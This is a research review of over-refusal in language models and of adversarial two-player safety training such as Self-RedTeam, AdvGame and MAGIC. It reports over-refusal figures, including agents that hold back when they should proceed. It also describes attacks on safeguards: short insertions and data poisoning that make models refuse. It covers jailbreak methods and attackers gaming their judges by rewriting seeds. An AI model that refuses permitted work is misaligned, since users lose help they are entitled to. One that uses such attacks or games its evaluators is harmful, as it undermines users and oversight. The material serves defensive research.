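The team argues that the overall refusal rate is a poor way to rank models, and uses Youden's J instead. In this report's notation, J = 1 − a − b, so it is 0 for a model that refuses at random and 1 for one that makes no mistakes. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', with no improvement in spotting dual-use requests. A weakness of J here is that it counts refusals of dual-use requests as correct, even though some of those requests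 could be legitimate. For example, designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin might lead to a treatment.

Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same policy code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute them more to how users access the models than to the models' weights. If they are right, training the model on better prompts would not remove these refusals. The systems through which users access models can also change without a new model release. *BioTIER* (2026), which pairs biology prompts that models should refuse with ones they should answer, re-ran four leading models in July 2026 to measure how far their behavior had drifted since May.

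Agents show a similar imbalance. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests how well agents decide whether to proceed with an action or hold back. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in only 1.0% of those where they should have held back.

### False refusals as an attack on users

Attackers can also deny other people a service by provoking refusals. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attackers who can insert text into another user's requests, for example by tampering with a prompt template on the user's computer. An innocent-looking insertion of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, block over 97% of legitimate requests.

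That result assumes access to the classifier's parameters, which is realistic for an openly released model. An attacker can also cause refusals by contaminating training data. With 20 poisoned examples, the team made a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of requests. They warn that such attacks could cause economic losses or harm public health where finance or healthcare systems depend on a language model.

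A filter can pass every ordinary test of over-refusal and still be vulnerable to text optimized to trigger it, because those tests don't include such text. Agents that read web pages and email may be especially exposed, since strangers can write part of what they read. GPT-Red's attacker received no reward for making an agent stop work, so it had no incentive to look for this weakness.

### Whether the training makes a model easier to misuse

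Helpfulness-only training favors answering everything, so in principle it should make a model easier to misuse. Experiments so far suggest the outcome depends on what else is in the training data and how the example replies are written.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TRIDENT-Core's safety data together with 3,000 refusal-triggering prompts. They trained one version to imitate helpful replies from GPT-4o and the other to prefer those replies to refusals, using direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows refusal rates, which should be high in the first two columns and low in the last two.

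| Training data | JailbreakV (jailbreaks) | HarmBench | XSTest, safe prompts | EVOREFUSE-TEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60% | 95% | 10% | 66% |
| Safety data only | 81% | 100% | 55% | 98% |
| Safety data and PHTest | 73% | 98% | 10% | 41% |
| Safety data and EVOREFUSE, imitation | 74% | 96% | 7% | 25% |
| Safety data and EVOREFUSE, DPO | 67% | 95% | 5% | 23% |

Both EVOREFUSE versions refused more jailbreaks and fewer safe prompts than the original model. But the increase in jailbreak refusals came from the safety data. Compared with training on safety data alone, adding the EVOREFUSE prompts lowered the refusal rate on jailbreaks by 7 points with imitation and 14 with DPO. It also cut refusals of XSTest's safe prompts by about 50 points, which most developers would consider a good trade.

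*FalseReject* comes closer to testing training on refusal-triggering prompts without separate safety data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues started from base models, which have had no safety training. Llama 3 8B, trained only on general reasoning examples, gave a safe reply to 17% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and a useful reply to 97% of FalseReject's benign prompts. When about a tenth of the training data came from FalseReject, both figures were 100%. Training on FalseReject also did not weaken models' resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, including GCG.

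The training prompts were all supposed to be benign, but they still made the model safer, probably because of the replies. Each reply distinguishes the safe reading of the request from the unsafe one, answers the first and warns about the second. A model can learn caution from such replies, but probably not from replies that simply comply.

A model that refuses fewer safe prompts can also end up rejecting too few toxic ones. Between the first and last versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Cui and colleagues tested, refusals of the safe prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version rejected only 62% of toxic prompts. OpenAI may have changed many things between versions, so this comparison does not isolate the cause. The trade-off was avoidable, since GPT-4 models refused about as few of the safe prompts and were much safer.

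Training only on harmful attacks has a clearer effect. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), it cut the attack success rate against an 8-billion-parameter model on WildJailbreak from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, but raised refusals of benign prompts that resembled jailbreaks from about 21% to between 74% and 84%. A control run showed that the attacks in the training data caused this rise, not fine-tuning in general.

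None of these studies tested the objective directly by training an already safe model only to comply with refusal-triggering prompts. Until someone does, the sensible precaution is to include harmful requests as well, either from a fixed dataset, as Wu and colleagues did, or from an attacker that seeks both kinds of failure.

### How far refusal stands in for helpfulness

A model that stops refusing can still be unhelpful. Its answer may be vague, bury the useful part in warnings or get the facts wrong, and a helpfulness-only attacker that counts refusals gets no reward for finding these failures. Wu and colleagues also counted only refusals in their fine-tuning results, so those results do not show whether the new answers were good.

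Zhang, Xu and colleagues separate full answers from "safe partial compliance", in which the model engages with the request but holds something back. These are approximate shares of replies to FalseReject's benign test prompts:

| Model | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.5% | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 17.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.4% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
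| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.3% | 18.3% | 25.4% |

Refusal rate alone is a poor measure of helpfulness. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters refuses less often than the one with 405 billion, but few users would find its answers to a difficult question more helpful. Partial answers made up roughly 30% to 40% of the Phi-4 models' replies, so counting only refusals would miss most of the difference between them and a model that answers in full.

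Another problem is that the team's main score counts partial answers as successes on both harmful and benign prompts, so a model that gave every request a cautious partial answer would score 100% on both. FalseReject's training replies follow much the same pattern, so the near-perfect scores after training don't show how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

Partial answers can hide harm as well as unhelpfulness. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models sometimes hedged on dual-use requests but still gave some help. Counting refusals would miss this pattern, and such replies are hard for the judge to label.

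An attacker could instead be rewarded based on the quality of the answer, much as AdvGRPO's defender is on benign requests. It would then also look for legitimate questions that draw vague or useless replies. But catching confident mistakes is much harder than recognizing a refusal, because the judge would need the right answer.

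## Attacking both at once

A two-sided attacker disguises harmful seeds as benign and makes benign seeds look suspicious, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything or answering everything.

The attack on benign seeds can also correct a rule that is too crude. Suppose the attacker has been hiding harmful requests in fiction:

1. The defender learns to refuse anything framed as a story.
2. Benign seeds framed as stories now draw refusals, so the attacker earns rewards for writing more of them.
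3. The defender loses reward on those refusals and has to find a better way to tell the two kinds of story apart.

Steps 2 and 3 never happen with a harm-only attacker. With a two-sided attacker, they depend on how well it can make benign requests look harmful. If its benign rewrites rarely draw refusals, training is one-sided in practice, even though the reward covers both errors.

The three main systems of this kind are Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC. All three take their seeds from WildJailbreak's plain prompts and were tested on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

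### An earlier game with one general score

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, had already described a game that could cover both errors without two kinds of seed. Their attacker writes a prompt x, the defender gives a reply y, and a reward model scores the reply. The defender tries to raise the following average and the attacker tries to lower it:

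mean of r(x, y) − D(x)

r is the score of the reply, and D is higher when the prompt differs from earlier attacks. The attacker can therefore gain by drawing out a worse reply or trying something new. If r measured overall quality, a needless refusal would score badly, so the attacker would have a reason to provoke one.

The experiments were narrower than the framework. The team set r to a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply was safe. A defender could get a top score by refusing everything, so the attacker in effect targeted only harm. The main results don't measure needless refusals, and the team left helpfulness for future work.

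Most of the improvement came from the variety of the attacks. On 2,000 red-teaming prompts collected by Anthropic, the ASR was 10.9% after standard reinforcement learning, 9.3% after the game without D, and 4.5% after the game with D. Without D, the attacker tended to converge on a single pattern of very toxic prompts, much as the attacker trained by Perez and colleagues converged on "invisible".

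### Self-RedTeam's rewards

Liu and colleagues replaced the single score with separate labels for harm and refusal. This table gives the core rewards for each outcome, assuming that a refusal is never harmful:

| Rewritten request | Defender's reply | Defender earns | Attacker earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | r_harm + r_refusal | −r_harm − r_refusal |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | r_harm − r_refusal | r_refusal − r_harm |
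| Harmful | Harmful answer | −r_harm − r_refusal | r_harm + r_refusal |
| Benign | Refusal | r_harm − r_refusal | r_refusal − r_harm |
| Benign | Harmless answer | r_harm + r_refusal | −r_harm − r_refusal |
| Benign | Harmful answer | r_refusal − r_harm | r_harm − r_refusal |

The attacker earns less for provoking a needless refusal than for eliciting a harmful answer. If both values are 1, a harmful answer to a harmful request earns 2, a refused benign request earns 0, and a failed attack earns -2. The attacker can still learn from the refusals, because training compares each reward with the batch average, and 0 is above average when most attacks fail.

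The attacker's written instructions don't quite match these rewards. For a benign seed, they tell it to trick the defender into a harmful response, and add that it loses if the defender treats the prompt as benign and complies. The attacker learns only from the reward that a refusal is worth provoking. AdvGame's instructions for benign seeds tell the attacker directly to provoke a refusal.

### One model in both roles

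Self-RedTeam uses a single model for both roles, so training updates the same weights with two opposite sets of rewards. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalize each role's rewards separately before combining them.

The attacker rewrites only half the seeds, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. The defender therefore trains on ordinary requests as well as disguised ones, with equal shares of plain harmful, rewritten harmful, plain benign and rewritten benign requests.

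Using one model saves memory and computation. A typical run took two to four hours on four data-center GPUs. Without the extra training on helpful answers, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone on fixed prompts.

Other researchers doubt that one model should play both roles. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues argue that the opposing goals pull the same weights in different directions. Both teams use separate models, but neither isolated the effect of sharing weights.

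A more practical problem is that when one model plays both roles, the caution it learns as a defender could make it a weaker attacker. Both teams found that the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B often refuses to write attacks.

### What the game adds to ordinary safety training

Liu and colleagues also trained each defender by reinforcement learning on fixed prompts, with no attacker. The table compares the two methods on WildJailbreak, both with the extra training on helpful answers. The last model is a version of Llama whose safety training was deliberately removed.

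| Model | ASR, original | ASR, fixed prompts | ASR, Self-RedTeam | Benign compliance, original | Benign compliance, fixed prompts | Benign compliance, Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 98.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
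| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 99.2% | 89.4% | 80.6% |

Self-RedTeam made all five models much harder to attack, and the four that began with safety training lost little compliance. Qwen2.5 7B lost 1.3 points, or about three of the 250 prompts. The four models with initial safety training also answered slightly more of XSTest's safe prompts than before.

Compared with training on fixed prompts, the game lowered the attack success rate against every model, but it also lowered every model's compliance with adversarial benign prompts. This is surprising, because a two-sided attacker is supposed to give the defender practice on such prompts. The attacker may have been better at disguising harm than at making benign requests look suspicious, or the reward may have put too much weight on harm.

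Despite this trade-off, Self-RedTeam has a lower combined loss, λa + (1 − λ)b, than training on fixed prompts for all five models whenever λ is above about 0.32.

The comparison doesn't show how much the attack on benign seeds contributed, because the defender that was trained on fixed prompts had no attacker. A better control would keep the game and the benign seeds but let the attacker rewrite only the harmful ones. None of the main ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system) for Self-RedTeam, AdvGame or MAGIC does this.

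The evidence is clearer that a changing defender keeps the attacks varied. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each of two attackers into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic, embedding the request in a detailed context, 86.3% of the time. The Self-RedTeam attacker, which trained against a changing defender, used its most common tactic only 29.8% of the time. Both attackers rewrote harmful and benign seeds, so the two-sided reward alone did not produce the variety.

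The resulting defenders also resisted attacks that adapt to their replies, though less well. On Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR's ASR fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. The defenders had trained only on single exchanges, and X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%.

### Whether hidden reasoning prevents over-refusal

The two-sided reward did not always prevent severe over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without the hidden reasoning that it normally writes before each attack or reply, its compliance on WildJailbreak's benign prompts fell to 52.8%. That version also lacked the training on helpful answers, so a comparison with the full system would overstate the effect of reasoning. The intermediate version separates the two changes:

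| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | ASR, WildJailbreak | Benign compliance, WildJailbreak | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.5% | 98.4% | 24.7% |
| Game only | 2.4% | 52.8% | 23.3% |
| Game and hidden reasoning | 14.0% | 85.2% | 17.7% |
| Game, hidden reasoning and helpful answers | 21.4% | 93.6% | 21.4% |

Both additions made the model more compliant and easier to attack. Adding reasoning raised compliance by 32.4 points and ASR by 11.6 points, which is a net improvement if the two errors count equally. Adding helpful answers raised compliance by 8.4 points and ASR by 7.4 points, which nearly cancel out, but it also restored some of the conversational quality that the version with reasoning had lost.

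The version trained only with the game still answered 98.5% of XSTest's safe prompts. A test with one style of prompt would have missed the problem, as with several of the harm-only systems.

Hidden reasoning doesn't seem to reduce over-refusal consistently. On Qwen2.5 7B, compliance was 95.2% without it and 94.0% with it. Wen and colleagues found that making MAGIC's defender reason before answering lowered its XSTest compliance from 94.5% to 70.0%.

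However, the two experiments changed different things. Liu and colleagues removed reasoning from both the attacker and the defender, whereas Wen and colleagues kept the attacker's reasoning and added reasoning to the defender. Reasoning may therefore have helped Llama mainly by improving the attacks. Liu and colleagues also found that attacks written without reasoning were the least varied of all, which would fit this explanation.

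### AdvGame's swapped goals

Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame so that its attacker cannot win by making the defender produce gibberish. They predict that if the attacker's reward were the reverse of the defender's, the game would not settle near a useful equilibrium and the defender would not be robust.

The table compares the reversed goals with the swapped ones that AdvGame uses:

| Seed | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal if the reward is reversed | Attacker's goal in AdvGame |
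|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A good deflection | Anything other than a good deflection, including gibberish | Compliance |
| Benign | Compliance | Anything other than compliance, including gibberish | A deflection |

A round of training goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed, and a judge checks that each keeps the seed's intent.
2. The defender, a separate model, replies twice to each version.
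3. The judge picks the better reply to each version by the defender's standard.
4. The judge compares those two winning replies by the attacker's standard, which decides which version of the prompt was the better attack.
5. Training makes the winning prompts and replies more likely and the losing ones less likely.

In step 4, the attacker has to succeed against the better of the defender's two replies. An attack that works only when the defender happens to reply badly is therefore less likely to win.

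The results for Qwen2.5 7B were strong on nearly every measure, while those for Llama 3.1 8B were mixed:

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, rewritten prompts, ASR | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak, ASR | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
| DAN, ASR | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts, ASR | 38.6% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 2.1% |
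| WildJailbreak, benign compliance | 100.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
| XSTest, benign compliance | 82.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 88.0% |
| Arena-Hard (quality of answers) | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame's Qwen model also resisted new attacks that the team ran against it. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. GCG, whose attacks need not be readable, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. Training had used only natural-language attacks.

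The attacker is useful on its own as a red-teaming tool. With ten attempts per harmful behavior, it broke the original Qwen model on 55.6% of behaviors, more than PAIR but fewer than GCG.

### Llama's loss of compliance

After AdvGame training, Llama refused about 30% of WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts, up from about 1%. Paulus and colleagues tested a model trained on harm alone, the released LLM-LAT version of the closely related Llama 3 8B, and it refused a similar share, 32%. The two models also had similar ASRs on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, 6.4% for AdvGame and 5.8% for LLM-LAT.

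AdvGame kept its advantage on other kinds of requests. Its Llama model answered 88.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 62.0% for LLM-LAT, and scored about twice as high on Arena-Hard. The 62.0% suggests that the 0.4% Liu and colleagues measured for their own LLM-LAT model was due more to their setup than to the method.

Paulus and colleagues attribute the gap between Llama and Qwen to a weak attacker. Writing a benign request that the defender will deflect is hard, and they think the Llama-based attacker found fewer ways to do it than the Qwen-based one. Llama's defender would then have had too little practice on benign prompts that look suspicious. In support, they note that Self-RedTeam had a similar gap in their tests, with 72.8% compliance on Llama and 98.4% on Qwen.

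The explanation is plausible, but the two models also had different judges, and the Llama attacker had its safety training removed. Training the Llama defender against the Qwen attacker would have been a more direct test. The team mentions a likely remedy, adding varied benign prompts written like jailbreaks, but left it out to keep the effect of the game clear.

### Whether the swapped goals cause the gains

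AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam doesn't show that swapping is better, because Paulus and colleagues report no run that reverses the defender's reward while leaving the rest of AdvGame unchanged. The systems also differ in their judges, in whether the attacker and defender share weights, and in compute. AdvGame runs could use 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, many times what Self-RedTeam needed.

AdvGame normally generates its training prompts and replies with a running average of each model's recent versions, and one ablation suggests that this matters more than the reward. When the team used the latest versions instead, Qwen's ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. This is worse than the 41.1% they measured for Self-RedTeam, even though the goals were still swapped.

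Swapping the goals doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal either. The team trained another version with GRPO, using numerical scores instead of comparisons. On Llama, this version cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 1.5%, but compliance with benign requests fell to 45.6%.

### MAGIC

MAGIC (Wen et al.) uses separate models, as AdvGame does, but keeps a zero-sum core reward, as Self-RedTeam does. It sets r_harm to 1 and r_refusal to 0.5, which gives a λ of 0.75. Refusing everything earns the defender an average of 1.0 per request, answering everything earns 0, and perfect behavior earns 1.5.

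Before the game starts, the attacker learns from examples that include 8,800 harmful prompts in 20 styles, with reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and disguised versions of 20,000 benign prompts. The attacker and defender then take turns training for 15 steps at a time.

| Model | WildJailbreak, ASR | WildJailbreak, benign compliance | XSTest, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
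| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.3% → 7.6% | 100.0% → 94.4% | 93.6% → 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9% → 14.7% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 90.8% → 93.2% |

The Llama result fits the explanation Paulus and colleagues gave for their own result. MAGIC's attacker had already been trained on thousands of disguised benign prompts, and Llama's compliance on such prompts fell by only 2.4 points, compared with 28.9 under AdvGame. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and MAGIC's Llama was also easier to attack on WildJailbreak.

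As with Self-RedTeam, attacks spread over several turns remained a serious weakness. In Wen and colleagues' tests, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.9% of harmful goals against the original Qwen2.5 7B and on 85.4% after MAGIC.

### What MAGIC's ablation shows

Wen and colleagues trained several reduced versions of MAGIC on Qwen2.5 7B:

| Training | WildJailbreak, ASR | WildJailbreak, benign compliance | XSTest, compliance | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
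|---|---|---|---|---|
| No game | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Attacker with no initial training or reasoning | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

The largest difference is between no game and a frozen attacker. The attack success rate was the same, but compliance on WildJailbreak's benign prompts was 42 points higher with the frozen attacker. An attacker that disguises benign requests could well have this effect even if it never improves.

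However, Wen and colleagues describe the version without a game as training on plain harmful prompts. If it received no benign prompts, that could explain the refusals just as well as the lack of an attacker. Its 99.6% on XSTest would then be odd, since a model rewarded only for refusing should also refuse more of XSTest's short, safe questions. Liu and colleagues trained a defender on fixed prompts that included benign ones, and it answered 98.5% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts before any extra training on helpful answers. The lack of an attacker is therefore not enough to cause a fall to 49.6%.

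Letting the attacker learn during the game raised compliance by another 5.2 points on WildJailbreak and 13.3 points on XSTest. But it raised the ASR by 7.1 points, which made the full system the easiest of the four to attack. On the two halves of WildJailbreak, the full system beats the one with a frozen attacker only if λ is below about 0.42. MAGIC's reward uses a λ of 0.75, and at that value the frozen attacker produced the better defender.

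The case for full MAGIC is stronger outside WildJailbreak. Training with the frozen attacker cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 33.7% to 23.5%, while full MAGIC lowered it only slightly. A developer who cares about ordinary conversation would probably accept full MAGIC's higher attack success rate.

AdvGame's ablation suggests the opposite for safety. Qwen's ASR on WildJailbreak was 16.6% after training with a frozen attacker that had learned only the required format, compared with 8.5% after training with one that kept improving. MAGIC's frozen attacker had already learned from thousands of examples, so a frozen attacker may be good enough if it starts out strong.

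### Whether MAGIC answers the gibberish objection

MAGIC shows that a zero-sum reward can produce a robust defender that still answers most benign requests. Its training formula includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which would discourage gibberish, but Wen and colleagues set the weight of that penalty to zero. Even so, AlpacaEval 2 win rates barely changed for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama. These results are good evidence against the general claim that zero-sum safety games fail in practice.

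It is weaker evidence against the objection to reversing AdvGame's own reward, because the two judges work differently. MAGIC's judge only labels replies as safe or unsafe and as refusals or not. Assuming it labels gibberish as safe and not a refusal, the attacker's core rewards would be:

| Seed | Refusal | Gibberish | Harmful answer | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
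| Benign | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The only outcome worse for MAGIC's attacker than gibberish is the refusal of a harmful seed, so the attacker has little incentive to seek gibberish. MAGIC's success therefore doesn't show what would happen with a judge like AdvGame's, which compares how well replies deflect or comply.

MAGIC's reward, like Self-RedTeam's, gives the defender no reason to answer benign requests well. This may be why Qwen2.5 14B's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0%, although other parts of the training could also have caused the drop. Swapping the attacker's goals would not fix the problem, because the defender's own reward has to depend on answer quality, as it does in AdvGame and AdvGRPO.

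### Training a classifier or a critic instead

A similar game can train the filter that screens a model's inputs and outputs. *Enhancing LLM Safety through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, by Deng, Yang and colleagues, describes DuoGuard, which trains a safety classifier together with a model that generates its training data. A classifier can also make two kinds of error, passing unsafe text or flagging safe text. The team says existing datasets contain few examples that are sensitive but safe, so classifiers learn shortcuts and raise false alarms. The generator supplies more training examples, including in languages other than English, where safety data is scarce.

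Deng and colleagues report that their classifier beat the previous best by nearly 10% on English benchmarks, despite being much smaller and 4.5 times faster. Such a classifier could reduce the refusals that training the model cannot fix because they are caused by safeguards outside it.

*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) introduces WaltzRL, which trains two models to cooperate rather than compete. One model drafts an answer, and the other suggests changes if the draft is unsafe or refuses needlessly. The second model is rewarded when its suggestions improve the answer, so both models benefit from a better answer. The paper reports that unsafe replies fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, and over-refusals from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench.

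The critic stays in use after training and steps in only when a draft needs correcting, so developers have to run a second model alongside the first. Because neither model is rewarded for finding prompts that cause failures, developers also have to supply those prompts.

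## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

An attacker learns from the judge's verdicts, so in practice its objective is whatever the judge rewards, even if its designers meant something else.

Fully judging an attack means checking whether the rewritten request kept its seed's intent, then whether the answer was harmful, whether it was a refusal, and whether it was useful. The order matters because a refusal is correct if the rewritten request is harmful but a mistake if the request is benign.

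### Whether the rewrite kept its intent

One of Self-RedTeam's benign seeds asks for a program that reads public government files. An attacker could rewrite this as a request for a program that steals classified ones. The defender would rightly refuse, but a judge that relied on the seed's benign label would count this as a needless refusal. The attacker would wrongly be credited with a win, and training would push the defender to comply with such requests.

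The attacker can also do the opposite and rewrite a harmful seed, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, as a harmless question about deleting one's own files. If the judge counts any answer to a harmful seed as a successful attack, the defender learns to refuse the harmless question.

Liu and colleagues keep the defender from learning these lessons by having the judge label the rewritten request. But their attacker can still gain by turning benign seeds harmful, because it gets a larger reward for a harmful answer to a harmful request than for a needless refusal. To discourage this, they add r_revision to the attacker's reward when the rewrite has the same label as its seed and subtract it when it does not. This is one term in a sum, so a large enough gain in the other terms can outweigh it.

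Suppose r_harm, r_refusal and r_revision are all 1, and ignore the reward for correct formatting. The attacker then has these options with a benign seed:

| Rewrite | Reward if the attack works | Reward if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Still benign | 1 (the defender refuses) | −1 (the defender answers) |
| Now harmful | 1 (the defender gives a harmful answer) | −3 (the defender refuses) |

If the defender refuses 10% of the faithful rewrites, the attacker gains by cheating when more than 55% of the harmful rewrites work. The success rate could stay above 55% against an easily jailbroken defender that never learned, but it should soon fall below that against a defender in training.

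This fits what happened when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender. Its attacks kept succeeding, but the share of faithful rewrites fell to about 60%. If half the seeds were harmful and half benign, an attacker could reach that figure by keeping every harmful seed harmful and only a fifth of the benign seeds benign, which would make it almost a harm-only attacker despite its two-sided reward.

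Comparing labels also leaves a loophole. An attacker that turned a request for malware into a request for insults would pass, since both are harmful. Paulus and colleagues instead ask AdvGame's judge whether the rewrite preserves the seed's meaning. Their instructions to the attacker define this differently for the two kinds of seed:

- For a harmful seed, an answer to the rewrite must also answer the seed.
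- For a benign seed, an answer to the seed must also answer the rewrite.

Therefore, only harmful rewrites can ask for more than their seeds did, which stops the attacker from adding a dangerous request to a benign rewrite.

AdvGame disqualifies unfaithful rewrites instead of deducting a penalty from the attacker's score. If only one of the attacker's two rewrites is faithful, that one wins regardless of how the defender replied. If neither is faithful, training skips the seed. The defender never trains on an unfaithful rewrite, and the attacker can't make up for one by succeeding elsewhere.

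Disqualification makes the judge's mistakes matter more, though. The most valuable benign rewrites look harmful, so the judge is especially likely to reject them by mistake. If it often does, the attacker will learn to write benign requests that look innocent, and these will rarely provoke a refusal.

### Whether the answer was harmful

Two classifiers can disagree about which answers are harmful, so changing the classifier changes the objective slightly. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with WildGuard as the judge and again with Qwen3Guard, a newer classifier, and averaged three runs of each. The Qwen3Guard version did better on eight of eleven measures and tied on one. For example, its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, against 48.9% for the WildGuard version.

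It did worse only on the two measures of benign compliance, which fell from 97.9% to 97.6% on WildJailbreak and from 96.0% to 94.9% on XSTest. These differences amount to at most three prompts and may be noise, but a stricter judge would have the same effect as a slightly higher λ.

Liu and colleagues use this experiment to argue that their defender did not just learn WildGuard's quirks. The argument is reasonable, because the model trained with Qwen3Guard also did well when WildGuard graded it. However, both classifiers and the defender can fail to recognize the same kinds of harm.

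Simple rules can close some loopholes that a judge might miss. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, since changing languages might get a reply past the judge. The attacker gets no reward for the quality of its prompt if the prompt contains code blocks, headers or numbered lists, since these suggest that the attacker has answered the harmful request instead of writing an attack.

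### Refusal labels and graded answers

After the harm check, designers still have to decide which harmless replies to prefer. On a harmful request, Self-RedTeam's reward favors a flat refusal over a harmless answer. AdvGame's judge has the opposite preference. The table compares them, with r_harm and r_refusal both set to 1:

| Reply to a harmful request | Self-RedTeam's reward | AdvGame's score out of 10 |
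|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0–2 |
| Flat refusal | 2 | 3–5 |
| Deflection that leaks minor practical details | −2 or 0, depending on the harm label | 6–7 |
| Deflection with only safe, related information | 0 | 8–10 |

AdvGame's scale encourages more useful replies, but it also ranks a deflection that leaks a little harmful information above a flat refusal. That may be acceptable for a question about shops that sell alcohol to minors, but it is much riskier for a question about weapons. The judge's instructions are to ignore how harmful the request is.

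### Safe-completion training

OpenAI moved from refusal labels to graded answers when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain the change in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had learned either to comply or to refuse. It fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Its response depended on the intent that the wording suggested, although the information would have been equally dangerous.

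Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives

Reinforcement learning then refines this behavior with the reward

r = h × s

Here s measures safety, from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance. Helpfulness, h, also runs from 0 to 1. A reply is directly helpful if it does what the user asked, and indirectly helpful if it explains a refusal well or offers a safe alternative. A deflection can therefore score higher than a flat refusal, even though neither has its own label.

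OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to judge whether a reply would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user was seeking instructions. A broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. Stated intent still matters, so someone who says they want to blow up a building should get a refusal even if they ask only for general information.

Developers can also improve refusals without changing when a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering refusals toward explanations and constructive help.

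### What safe completions changed

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among the malicious prompts, it gave unsafe replies slightly more often to requests for help with wrongdoing, but the team thinks these extra failures were mostly mild.

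Its safe replies were also more helpful. On a four-point scale, they scored more than one point higher for malicious prompts and gained less for the others. Some of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 and a reply with safety advice 2. A model could therefore gain a point by adding advice to its refusals, whether or not users wanted it.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, give a more independent check. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior:

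| Comparison | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Same model: refusal training → safe completions | 87% → 90% | 30% → 53% |
| o3 → GPT-5 Thinking | 85% → 90% | 32% → 56% |

The first row is the better evidence about the method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

The remaining failures were also less severe. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, suggests this is because the training makes models more cautious about potentially unsafe content even when they comply.

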